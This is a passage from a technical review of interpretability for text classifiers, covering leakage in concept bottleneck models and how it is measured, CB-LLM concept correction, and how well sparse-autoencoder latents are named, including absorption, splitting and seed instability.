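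Rounding does not help when many features are each weakly related to the label. Suppose each yes-or-no feature matches the label on 60% of texts, and the features make their errors independently. A majority vote, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, is right 60% of the time with one feature, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101, even if none of the features has a name relevant to the label.

Researchers noticed leakage soon after CBMs took their current form. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises two of the first studies. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a score, and found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box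 Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that real-valued scores let the head use information about other concepts or the label.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead predicted the label from rounded scores. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that rounded scores also leak, though less. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) still treats a bottleneck as free of leakage by construction if its scores are rounded and its two parts are trained separately.

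Separate training removes the incentive to store label information in the scores, but it probably cannot prevent errors that happen to correlate with the label. For example, if a detector for praise of the acting also responds to general enthusiasm, its yes-or-no output will contain information about the rating that the true concept lacks.

### Random labels, random concepts and random models

Control tasks come from research on probes for text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% of parts of speech right and 70% of random labels, its selectivity is 25 points. In their experiments, linear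 probes were more selective than small neural networks that did about equally well on the real task.

Control tasks need some adjustment for whole texts, because texts rarely recur and no classifier can predict random labels for new ones. A researcher can instead shuffle the training labels and measure how well the classifier fits them. A linear head on tens of thousands of latents can often fit any labelling of a few thousand texts, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the latents represent the stated concepts. Control tasks measure the classifier's capacity to memorise, but they don't test whether the latents match their names.

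Replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones tests more directly whether accuracy depends on their names. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using one list of 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters and another of terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks built on either list exceeded 85% accuracy.

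These bottlenecks computed each concept score as a weighted sum of the image's activations and then applied a linear head. Two linear steps in a row amount to one. If the activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, two meaningless concepts might have the scores

$$c_1 = a_1 + a_2, \qquad c_2 = a_1 - a_2.$$

If the best classifier on the activations uses $3a_1 - a_2$, the head can reproduce it exactly as $c_1 + 2c_2$. With enough concepts pointing in different directions, the head can match any linear probe on the activations, whatever the concepts are called.

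Tapli and colleagues inserted a ReLU layer into the part of the model that computes the concept scores. With this layer, accuracy on ImageNet100 depended on which concepts were listed: the version with relevant concepts, which also learned from a linear probe's outputs, reached 85.47%, and irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts was still about 60% across 100 classes, so the layer only partly reduced their usefulness. Tapli and colleagues call for further leakage tests on the models that learn from a probe.

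They also propose a check that requires no training. For each image, they take the 100 most similar concepts, convert the similarities into probabilities, and calculate the entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. The maximum is about 4.61, when all 100 probabilities are equal. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50, and random strings 4.57. On bird photographs, the human-chosen attributes averaged 4.31 and the legal terms 4.49, so the check separates good lists from bad ones less clearly there.

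These experiments used images, but the algebra also applies to text classifiers that put a linear head directly on embedding similarities, since a dot product with a concept's embedding is a weighted sum of the entries in the text's embedding. It doesn't apply exactly to CB-LLMs or SAE latents, because both set some values to zero before the head. For those, only an experiment can show how much the choice of concepts matters. Stammer and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on images by selecting AnyBottle's latents at random, and found that it needed more concepts but lost little accuracy.

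A random-model baseline for text replaces the language model's weights with random numbers, trains an SAE on the resulting activations and fits the same head. The random model has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which words are in the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents from random models got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

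The random-model baseline could also be accurate on easy tasks. Max-pooling latents that respond to single words gives the head a list of the words present. On Yelp, a linear classifier on short word sequences slightly outperformed the learned features of Radford and colleagues. A head on SAE latents would have to clearly beat the random-model baseline to show that its accuracy depends on anything the language model learned.

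### A cap on the number of features

Limiting how many features the head may use is a simple way to guard against many weak features reaching high accuracy by majority vote. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) introduced a measure of how many the head uses, the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. Sun and colleagues describe it as a way to control leakage and compare bottlenecks fairly. In the example above, a cap of 11 would lower the accuracy of the weak features from 98% to 75%, while a single feature that matched the label on 90% of texts would still be 90% accurate.

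A study of image bottlenecks suggests that long concept lists inflate accuracy. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave three published methods the 112 standard bird attributes instead of the original papers' lists, which could contain up to ten thousand concepts. All three methods were less accurate than the original papers had reported. Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists preserve more information about the label even when individual concepts mean nothing.

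Researchers working on text have often run comparisons that cap the number of features, though usually to keep explanations short. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, for example, probes on 20 latents fell further behind raw-activation probes than probes on 100 latents did. The extra 80 latents could be weak correlates of the label or parts of a relevant concept that the SAE has split up, and a cap penalises both. The film-review head needs only two features, so a cap also would not detect leakage within a score.

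### Measuring leakage against the true concepts

If texts have true concept labels, a researcher can measure how much the scores reveal about the class beyond those labels. Makonnen and colleagues write the true concepts as $c$, the model's scores as $\hat c$ and the class as $y$, and define leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the class given the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. In the film-review example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the scores leak 1 bit. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their log losses to estimate the two terms.

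Makonnen and colleagues tested this estimate of leakage on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The data had 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and five classes. The estimates generally fell as the extra information decreased, most reliably when the two classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be negative. The researchers attribute this to noise and limits of the implementation. It can happen, for example, when the second classifier overfits its additional inputs.

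Parisini and colleagues instead examine one score at a time. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

and they average it over the concepts. The acting score scores 1 because its exact value determines the class, the cast score scores 0, and the average is 0.5. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much the scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

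One check on these measures is to correct all of a model's concept scores, as a user might, and subtract its resulting accuracy from that of a head trained on the true concepts. A large difference means that the model's head relied on something the corrections removed. On a synthetic tabular dataset, two models scored almost the same on ordinary measures, with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and label accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. After full correction, one matched the head trained on true concepts and the other fell 30 points short.

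Across eight synthetic and real datasets, CTL correlated with this shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for bottlenecks with rounded scores. CTL seems a useful warning sign, but averaging can hide leakage spread over many scores. For example, if the true concepts are unrelated to the label but 101 scores each match it 60% of the time, each score carries only 0.03 bits. The average CTL is then 0.03, although the scores together allow 98% accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues' measure considers all the scores together and would give about 0.9 bits.

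Parisini and colleagues also used their measures to look for causes of leakage. Giving concept accuracy more weight in joint training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Real-valued scores for yes-or-no concepts contributed to it, as did an incomplete concept list. Leakage can also arise, particularly with linear heads, when the label depends on a combination that a weighted sum cannot compute, such as "not" with "good", because joint training can reduce its loss by storing the result in one of the scores.

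### Adding concepts from least to most related

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on up to all $k$. One classifier receives the true labels and the other receives the model's predicted scores. The early concepts should be of little use, so if the predicted scores do much better than the true labels, the scores contain information other than the concepts.

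With $F_\ell$ for the F1 score using the first $\ell$ concepts, the measure is

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_\ell \max\left(0,\; F_\ell^{\text{predicted}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}}\right)}{\sum_\ell \left(1 - F_\ell^{\text{true}}\right)}.$$

Take a model with three concepts.

| Concepts used | True labels | Predicted scores | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| First two | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
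| All three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.35. The true labels leave room for improvements of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1, so LEAK is 0.35.

Debole and colleagues tested five kinds of image bottleneck. One used human concept labels, and the other four got their concept information from vision-language models, which match images with text. The celebrity task was to predict gender from 39 attributes, and the shapes task was to detect a red pill-shaped object. Each cell gives LEAK first, then the F1 score for the class.

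| Source of concept information | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (standard CBM) | 0.18 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.69 |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVA | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.66 |
| CLIP similarity, used directly (LaBo) | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.27 |
| CLIP similarity, learned (LF-CBM) | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.68 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.60 |

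Human concept labels did not prevent leakage, which averaged 41% of the maximum possible on the celebrity photographs. The object-detector model leaked little on the shapes, but its scores also contained almost no information about the label, so a low value is not necessarily a good result. Because the classifiers are linear, LEAK counts only information that a linear head could use.

LEAK, like the scores of Parisini and colleagues, needs only concept labels, predicted scores and class labels, so it could be run on the film reviews that Tan and colleagues labelled for acting and storyline. SAE latents are harder to test because they have no stated concepts at first. Someone must name a latent and then label texts for the named concept, and any error in the name will look like leakage.

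### A correction that uses the class label

In CB-LLM classifiers, label information enters the concept scores through a step that Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction. ChatGPT lists the concepts class by class, so every concept belongs to a class. Sun and colleagues first score the training texts by their similarity to each concept. They then leave a score unchanged if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's own class, and set all other scores to zero.

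Consider a mixed review that praises the actors and complains about the plot. The similarities below are invented.

| Concept | Class | Similarity | Target if labelled negative | Target if labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong acting | Positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clever humour | Positive | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weak plot | Negative | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Poor sound | Negative | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

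The bottleneck layer learns to find different concepts in the same text depending on its class label. Only concepts from the correct class can have nonzero targets, so the targets reveal the label of nearly every training text. Training the layer to reproduce these targets therefore also trains it to classify.

The step repairs some wrong similarities, as Sun and colleagues intend. For example, a positive review that discusses the plot may be similar to "weak plot" merely because both mention plots. But the step also deletes concepts that are present, such as strong acting in a negative review. The target for "strong acting" then means something closer to "strong acting in a film the reviewer liked".

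The correction can make a concept score much more informative about the class. Suppose 40% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones praise the acting, and the classes are equally common. The true concept carries 0.03 bits about the class. After the correction, the target is nonzero in 40% of positive reviews and in no negative ones, so it carries 0.24 bits. Under Parisini and colleagues' definition, a layer that learned this target perfectly would have a CTL of 0.20 for the concept. These figures are inferred from the formulas, not measured on CB-LLMs.

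The correction improved test accuracy on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | RoBERTa without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.9012 | 0.9407 | 0.9462 |
| Yelp | 0.9312 | 0.9806 | 0.9778 |
| AG News | 0.9009 | 0.9453 | 0.9508 |
| DBpedia | 0.9831 | 0.9928 | 0.9917 |

These accuracies are valid because the model does not use the labels of test texts, but they cannot establish that the listed concepts are sufficient for the task. The column without correction is better evidence of whether they are, because its concept targets do not use the class labels. It shows a gap of 4 to 5 points on three datasets.

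Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms a bottleneck whose concept labels come from a language model. In their results, it did better only on AG News, by 0.4 points. The bottleneck with language-model labels did better on SST-2 (0.9270), Yelp (0.9534) and DBpedia (0.9843), although it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

A control experiment could test whether the accuracy gain comes from the class labels or from the concepts. Before applying the correction, a researcher would assign all the positive concepts to the negative class and vice versa. The targets would still separate the classes, so accuracy should hardly change if the gain comes from the labels. The neuron named "clever humour" would then respond to negative reviews, so its name would be wrong.

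### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Almudévar and colleagues regard leakage as a flaw in how researchers train CBMs. The usual concept loss encourages each score to predict its concept but does not penalise other information in the score. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the entire input and still have a low concept loss.

To measure this, they left some known properties of images out of the concept list and tested whether the scores still contained information about them. On one set of artificial images, the scores of a standard CBM removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about properties that were relevant to the label, beyond what the true concepts explained, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network's features. The CBM's scores also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about a property that was irrelevant to the label. On bird photographs, the figure for relevant properties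 was only 3.8%, the same as for the ordinary network.

Their alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty when a score cannot be predicted from its true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It therefore penalizes any variation around those two values, like the 0.1 differences in the film reviews. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the artificial images fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the scores still predicted their concepts perfectly. Almost all of the standard model's accuracy beyond that level must have come from information outside the concept list. On the birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such losses are not a defect, because the models rely less on information unrelated to their concepts.

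Espinosa Zarlenga replies that few people will use a model that gives up so much accuracy. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some other source of information. He proposes allowing "benign leakage", in which the representation must contain the label information that the concepts lack. The information about each concept must also sit in a known part of the representation, so that a user can edit the concept without destroying the other information.

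To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels predicted with all the concepts set to their true values, much as Marcou and colleagues did for their residual channel. The main test used 22 bird concepts and a linear head with another 500 unlabelled dimensions. This model reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a bottleneck trained in two independent parts. Its concept predictions were about as good, with an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. Its label accuracy was also higher when averaged over different numbers of corrected concepts.

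He also compared the five largest weights for each bird species. The leaky model and the independent one shared an average of 4.31 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics have yet to specify a sense in which a well-trained leaky model is less interpretable. He concedes that leakage can do harm, since some leaky models trained without the extra loss stopped responding to corrections.

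Two points weaken this evidence. First, 22 concepts can support much higher accuracy than 47.61%. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the true values of 22 bird concepts reached 84.9%, so poor concept prediction probably explains much of the gap that Espinosa Zarlenga attributes to an incomplete list. Second, the comparison of weights leaves out the other 517 inputs. Many small contributions from unlabelled dimensions can outweigh five large ones, as in the majority vote, so the largest weights could match even when the reasons for a particular prediction differ.

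Editing is also a limited test of an explanation. Parisini and colleagues found that among models that represent each concept by a vector, those with more leakage could respond better to corrections. They illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. If its score for tumour grade also encodes signs that the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change that information too.

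Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition is meant to rule out such a model, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar separation as future work, using an extra variable to hold useful information that the concepts lack. They still disagree, mostly about how much an incomplete explanation is worth. With a linear head, the list of contributions shows the extra information as an unnamed amount if it has its own dimension, but as evidence about the acting if it is mixed into the score for "strong acting".

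## Human and automated judgements of what the features mean

An SAE latent's name can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use language models both to name them and to check the names.

### Naming a latent and scoring the name

For AnyBottle's text latents, Stammer and colleagues used a standard procedure known as automated interpretability. A language model reads the documents that activate a latent most strongly and writes one sentence about what they have in common. A model then gets this sentence and 20 other documents, ten that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly or not at all. It rates how strongly it expects the latent to respond to each. If $p_i$ is the rating for document $i$ and $a_i$ is the true activation, the score is their Pearson correlation,

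$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the ratings and activations lie on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if the description doesn't help predict the activations. The method is usually explained with a second model making the predictions, but here Qwen2.5-14B both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

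The score depends heavily on which documents the test includes. A description that is too broad lowers the score only if some of the inactive documents fit it. Suppose a latent responds only to baseball and the model describes it as "sport". If the ten inactive documents are all about business, the model predicts every document correctly from that description and the score is 1. If five of them are about football, the model wrongly predicts that those five activate the latent, and the score falls to 0.58.

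Descriptions can also miss what weak activations represent, because they are based on the strongest examples. Suppose a latent has the value 5 on 100 match reports and 0.5 on 5,000 other articles that contain numbers. The description "match reports" would score above 0.99 on a sample of ten match reports, five of the other articles and five documents where the latent is inactive. But five-sixths of the latent's total activation, and so of its total contribution to a linear head, comes from articles that are not match reports.

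Stammer and colleagues also exclude a latent from the average when the model gives every document the same rating, because the correlation is then undefined. A description that leads to identical ratings is useless for prediction, so excluding such latents can inflate the average.

In their image experiments, an AI agent could generate and edit pictures to find out, for example, whether a latent responded to an object's colour or its shape. The agent still made mistakes, such as naming one latent after a petrol-pump nozzle when several of the pictures that activated the latent more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen latents but not for thousands.

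### Scores for AnyBottle's latents

The table compares the latents that AnyBottle selected with samples from the whole dictionary. Each sample contained 200 latents active on at least five test documents.

| Dataset and teacher | Selected latents | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 0.469 | 0.327 |
| PubMed, trained | 0.526 | 0.453 |
| AG News, prompted | 0.094 | 0.157 |
| PubMed, prompted | 0.146 | 0.087 |

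With a trained teacher, the selected latents were easier to describe than those in the samples. This may be partly because AnyBottle tends to select latents that recur across several texts, while the samples were drawn equally from five bands of activation frequency, from rare to common. Samples with the same frequencies as the selected latents would make a fairer comparison.

Even the highest average, 0.526, is modest, because the ratings for a latent with that score account for about 28% of the variance in its activations on the test documents.

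Scores were much lower with the prompted teacher, and on AG News the selected latents scored worse than the samples. A poor teacher cannot fully explain this, because the samples scored poorly too and these experiments also used a different language model and dictionary. Still, AnyBottle classified about 70% of AG News articles correctly using latents whose descriptions hardly helped predict their activations.

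### What human raters were asked

Sun and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate their CB-LLM classifiers. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name and the five texts that activated its neuron most strongly, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. The study covered each model's five most strongly activated concepts on each dataset, and three workers rated each concept, giving 15 ratings per model and dataset.

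| Dataset | CB-LLM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |

In the second task, workers saw a text and two explanations of its predicted class, each listing the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. Workers considered the CB-LLM explanation clearly better in 27.7% of comparisons and slightly better in 22.3%. They considered the other explanation clearly better in 14.8% and slightly better in 13.8%. They rated the two equally good in 13.8%. These shares add up to 92.4%, so the exact split is uncertain.

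Sun and colleagues are also unclear about what they compared the CB-LLM with. In the main text they name a bottleneck trained on concept labels from a language model, but in the appendix they describe a baseline with randomly chosen texts and explanations. The sample question in the appendix looks more like the random baseline, since one of its explanations for a negative prediction begins with "Excellent odor removal". Doing better than random choices would be much weaker evidence than doing better than a trained bottleneck.

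Neither task shows whether a neuron's name fits its weaker activations. The second task also measures how plausible an explanation seems, since workers cannot see why the model made its prediction.

Some of the explanations that Sun and colleagues publish for randomly chosen texts don't match the text. One film review praises "a very witty take on change, risk and romance" and mentions neither cast nor costumes, but the largest contribution to its positive prediction comes from "Stellar and diverse ensemble cast" and the third largest from "Stylish and unique costumes". For a Yelp review of an acrobatics show, the top concept is "Engaging podcasts". Leakage is a likely cause, because the correction step trained these neurons to respond only to texts of their own class.

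Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a concept from the classifier. Removing "Overpriced" changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model, trained to predict whether one statement follows from another, classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as strongly implying "overpriced". For "Unappetizing food", the figure was 313 out of 370 (85%). This is better evidence than plausible explanations because it connects a neuron's name to its effect on predictions. But interpreting the 79% requires knowing what share of all negative reviews imply "overpriced". If that share were also near 79%, the result would provide little information about this neuron in particular.

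### People naming concepts for themselves

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs ran a stricter study of the concept library behind Steerling-8B. They worried that one language model might give a fluent name to a set of words that only happened to occur together, and that another would then approve it. So they had people name the evidence before anyone judged the existing names.

The evidence for each concept was a list of words that are unusually common in passages labelled with it. The measure is lift:

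$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. The researchers removed very rare words, which can have a high lift by chance.

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They named each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52, with 55% at 4 or 5, 27% at 3, and 17% at 1 or 2.

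In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library, named by a language model | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject hierarchy | 2.08 |
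| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

When raters compared a library name with a human-written one for the same word list, they preferred the library name with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). They gave the wrong names low scores, which shows that they did not accept any plausible phrase. The study is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it does not test Steerling's own concept scores, because the words came from passages that a separate model had labelled.

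In the CB-LLM and Guide Labs studies, the concepts had names before the classifier or language model learned them. Steerling also has about 100,000 concepts that it learned without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies these by the tokens each one makes more likely. These concepts include British spellings, "you" in six languages and broken text encoding.

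Most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's own vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model that judged the top tokens and labels of each concept gave both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for "crispness". No person tried to recover the concepts from the tokens, so this evaluation is vulnerable to the problem that Madsen and colleagues designed their human study to avoid. It also concerns the words a concept promotes in the output, whereas a text classifier depends on which texts activate the concept.

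### When a good name covers only part of a concept

A latent can have a clear meaning and still respond to only part of the concept that a classifier needs. One cause is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, every football report is also about sport, so an SAE with a latent for each would have to activate both. It can use one fewer active latent by adding the sport direction to the football latent's dictionary item and keeping the sport latent at zero.

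*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates absorption with artificial data containing four features, one of which occurred only alongside a more general one. In the trained SAE, the latent for the general feature responded only when the specific feature was absent, and the dictionary vector for the specific feature's latent was the sum of the two features' directions. The paper proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting, so more training on the same objective is unlikely to remove it.

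The pattern also appears in language model latents that detect a word's first letter. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for "starts with S" that might respond to 95% of such tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. Absorption can also be partial, where the general latent responds weakly and other latents compensate.

Splitting spreads a concept over several latents, none of which covers all of it. An SAE might have separate latents for football, tennis, cricket, cycling and swimming, but none for sport in general.

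The latents also depend on the random seed used to start training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

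To see how each problem affects a classifier, suppose 200 of 1,000 articles are about sport, including 40 about football, and each latent below is active on exactly the articles that match its description. The classifier can use only one latent to predict whether an article is about sport. Always answering "no" would be 80% accurate.

| Dictionary | Latents for sport (articles) | Accuracy with the best latent | Latents needed for 100% | Active on a report of a football match in Spain |
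|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Sport (200) | 100% | 1 | Sport |
| Absorption | Sport except football (160), football (40) | 96% | 2 | Football |
| Splitting | Five sports (40 each) | 84% | 5 | Football |
| First seed | Ball sports (120), other sports (80) | 92% | 2 | Ball sports |
| Second seed | Sport in Europe (150), sport elsewhere (50) | 95% | 2 | Sport in Europe |

All five dictionaries contain enough information to identify every sports article, so a head that can use all the latents reaches 100% accuracy. A strict limit on the number of latents lowers accuracy in all but the ideal case. This is one reason a sparse head can be less accurate than a probe on raw activations, even when the SAE has kept the information about the concept.

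Absorption can make a latent's name misleading. An analyst might name the larger latent "sport" because all its strongest examples are about sport. But the latent is inactive on football reports, so they would seem to contain no sport. The name could still score well in an automated test unless the sample of inactive documents included football. Anyone who switched off this latent to remove sport from the features would leave every football report detectable.

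When a general concept is split across several latents, each latent's name can be correct, but the explanation leaves out the general concept. If the head can use only two of the five latents, the classifier may appear to rely on football and tennis in particular. With the two seeds, the same article gets two different explanations, each of which accurately describes the active latent.

*SAEBench* detects splitting by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time. If an extra latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than a set threshold, it counts as part of the split. For the five sports, F1 rises from 0.33 with one latent to 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and 1. With a threshold of 0.1, all five would count. But adding the football latent in the absorption example also raises F1, from 0.89 to 1. Someone therefore has to look at which texts each latent misses to tell splitting from absorption.

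Differences between seeds may affect accuracy less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

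Gerasimov and colleagues also found a reason why individual latents fail to reappear. In artificial data, SAEs with different seeds recovered the same small group of dimensions but divided it into different latents. The two seeds in the table are similar, in that both pairs of latents cover the same 200 articles. As with rotated factors, a head with access to the whole group would be about equally accurate with either set of latents, but its explanation would change.

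### Using latents to study a collection of texts

Some researchers use latents to suggest what distinguishes one group of texts from another. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the three steps of one such method, HypotheSAEs, by Movva and colleagues (2025). First, an SAE converts the embedding of each document into latents. A statistical model, such as a linear regression with an L1 penalty, then selects the latents that best predict an outcome. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate each selected latent with documents that do not activate it, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

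The second step is essentially a sparse linear head, though it is used to find hypotheses rather than to classify new texts. Comparing active with inactive documents should help the language model avoid names that fit both. But this comparison leaves out weak activations, and it may include few inactive documents that closely resemble the active ones.

A latent can also predict the outcome for an uninteresting reason. If reviewers in one city give more stars and also mention parking more often, a latent for parking will predict the number of stars. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* therefore selects latents while accounting for other variables the researcher specifies, such as the city.

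*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to compare the answers of chat models. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for further context or details more often than GPT-5 does. Others concern surface details such as formatting and corrupted characters, and a classifier that relied on these would be a poor guide to what the texts mean.

Hypotheses found in this way need a separate test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends combining the search for hypotheses with statistical methods for testing many at once. If 10,000 latents had no relation to the outcome, about 500 would still pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. The paper's SAE was trained on a separate collection of texts, so the features were not fitted to the data under study.

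A latent can be reliably associated with an outcome even if its name is wrong. To test a hypothesis about parking and star ratings, someone would have to label new reviews for whether they mention parking, then check whether those labels predict the ratings.

### Looking for classifier errors

SAEfarer, the tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, helps people find latents connected with a classifier's mistakes. For each latent, the tool collects the texts in which at least one token activates that latent and counts their predicted and true classes. Users can then rank the latents by a particular kind of error, such as how often the classifier labels their texts "Business" when the correct class is "Sci/Tech".

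A latent can also have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of texts wrong and each of 6,144 latents is active on five texts. If errors were unrelated to the latents, about 12 latents would still have at least three errors among their five texts. SAEfarer shows how often each latent is active, which helps users recognise rates based on very few texts.

Five doctoral students familiar with SAEs tried the tool in two-hour video sessions. After some practice, each spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier of AG News articles. They generally found the rankings helpful. Some came across latents with high error rates where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable, but they could not tell from the short excerpts on screen whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

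The students also found that some latents had no clear interpretation. The activations of others were hard to reproduce, because an excerpt could activate a latent differently when copied without the rest of its article. One student thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. Several students wanted to see which latents were active together, which would help reveal splitting and absorption.

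The pilot was designed to assess the tool's usability, so it is weak evidence that people can use latents to diagnose a classifier correctly. A stronger test would plant a known fault in a classifier, such as a misleading cue in its training texts, and measure whether people find the fault more often with the latents than without them.
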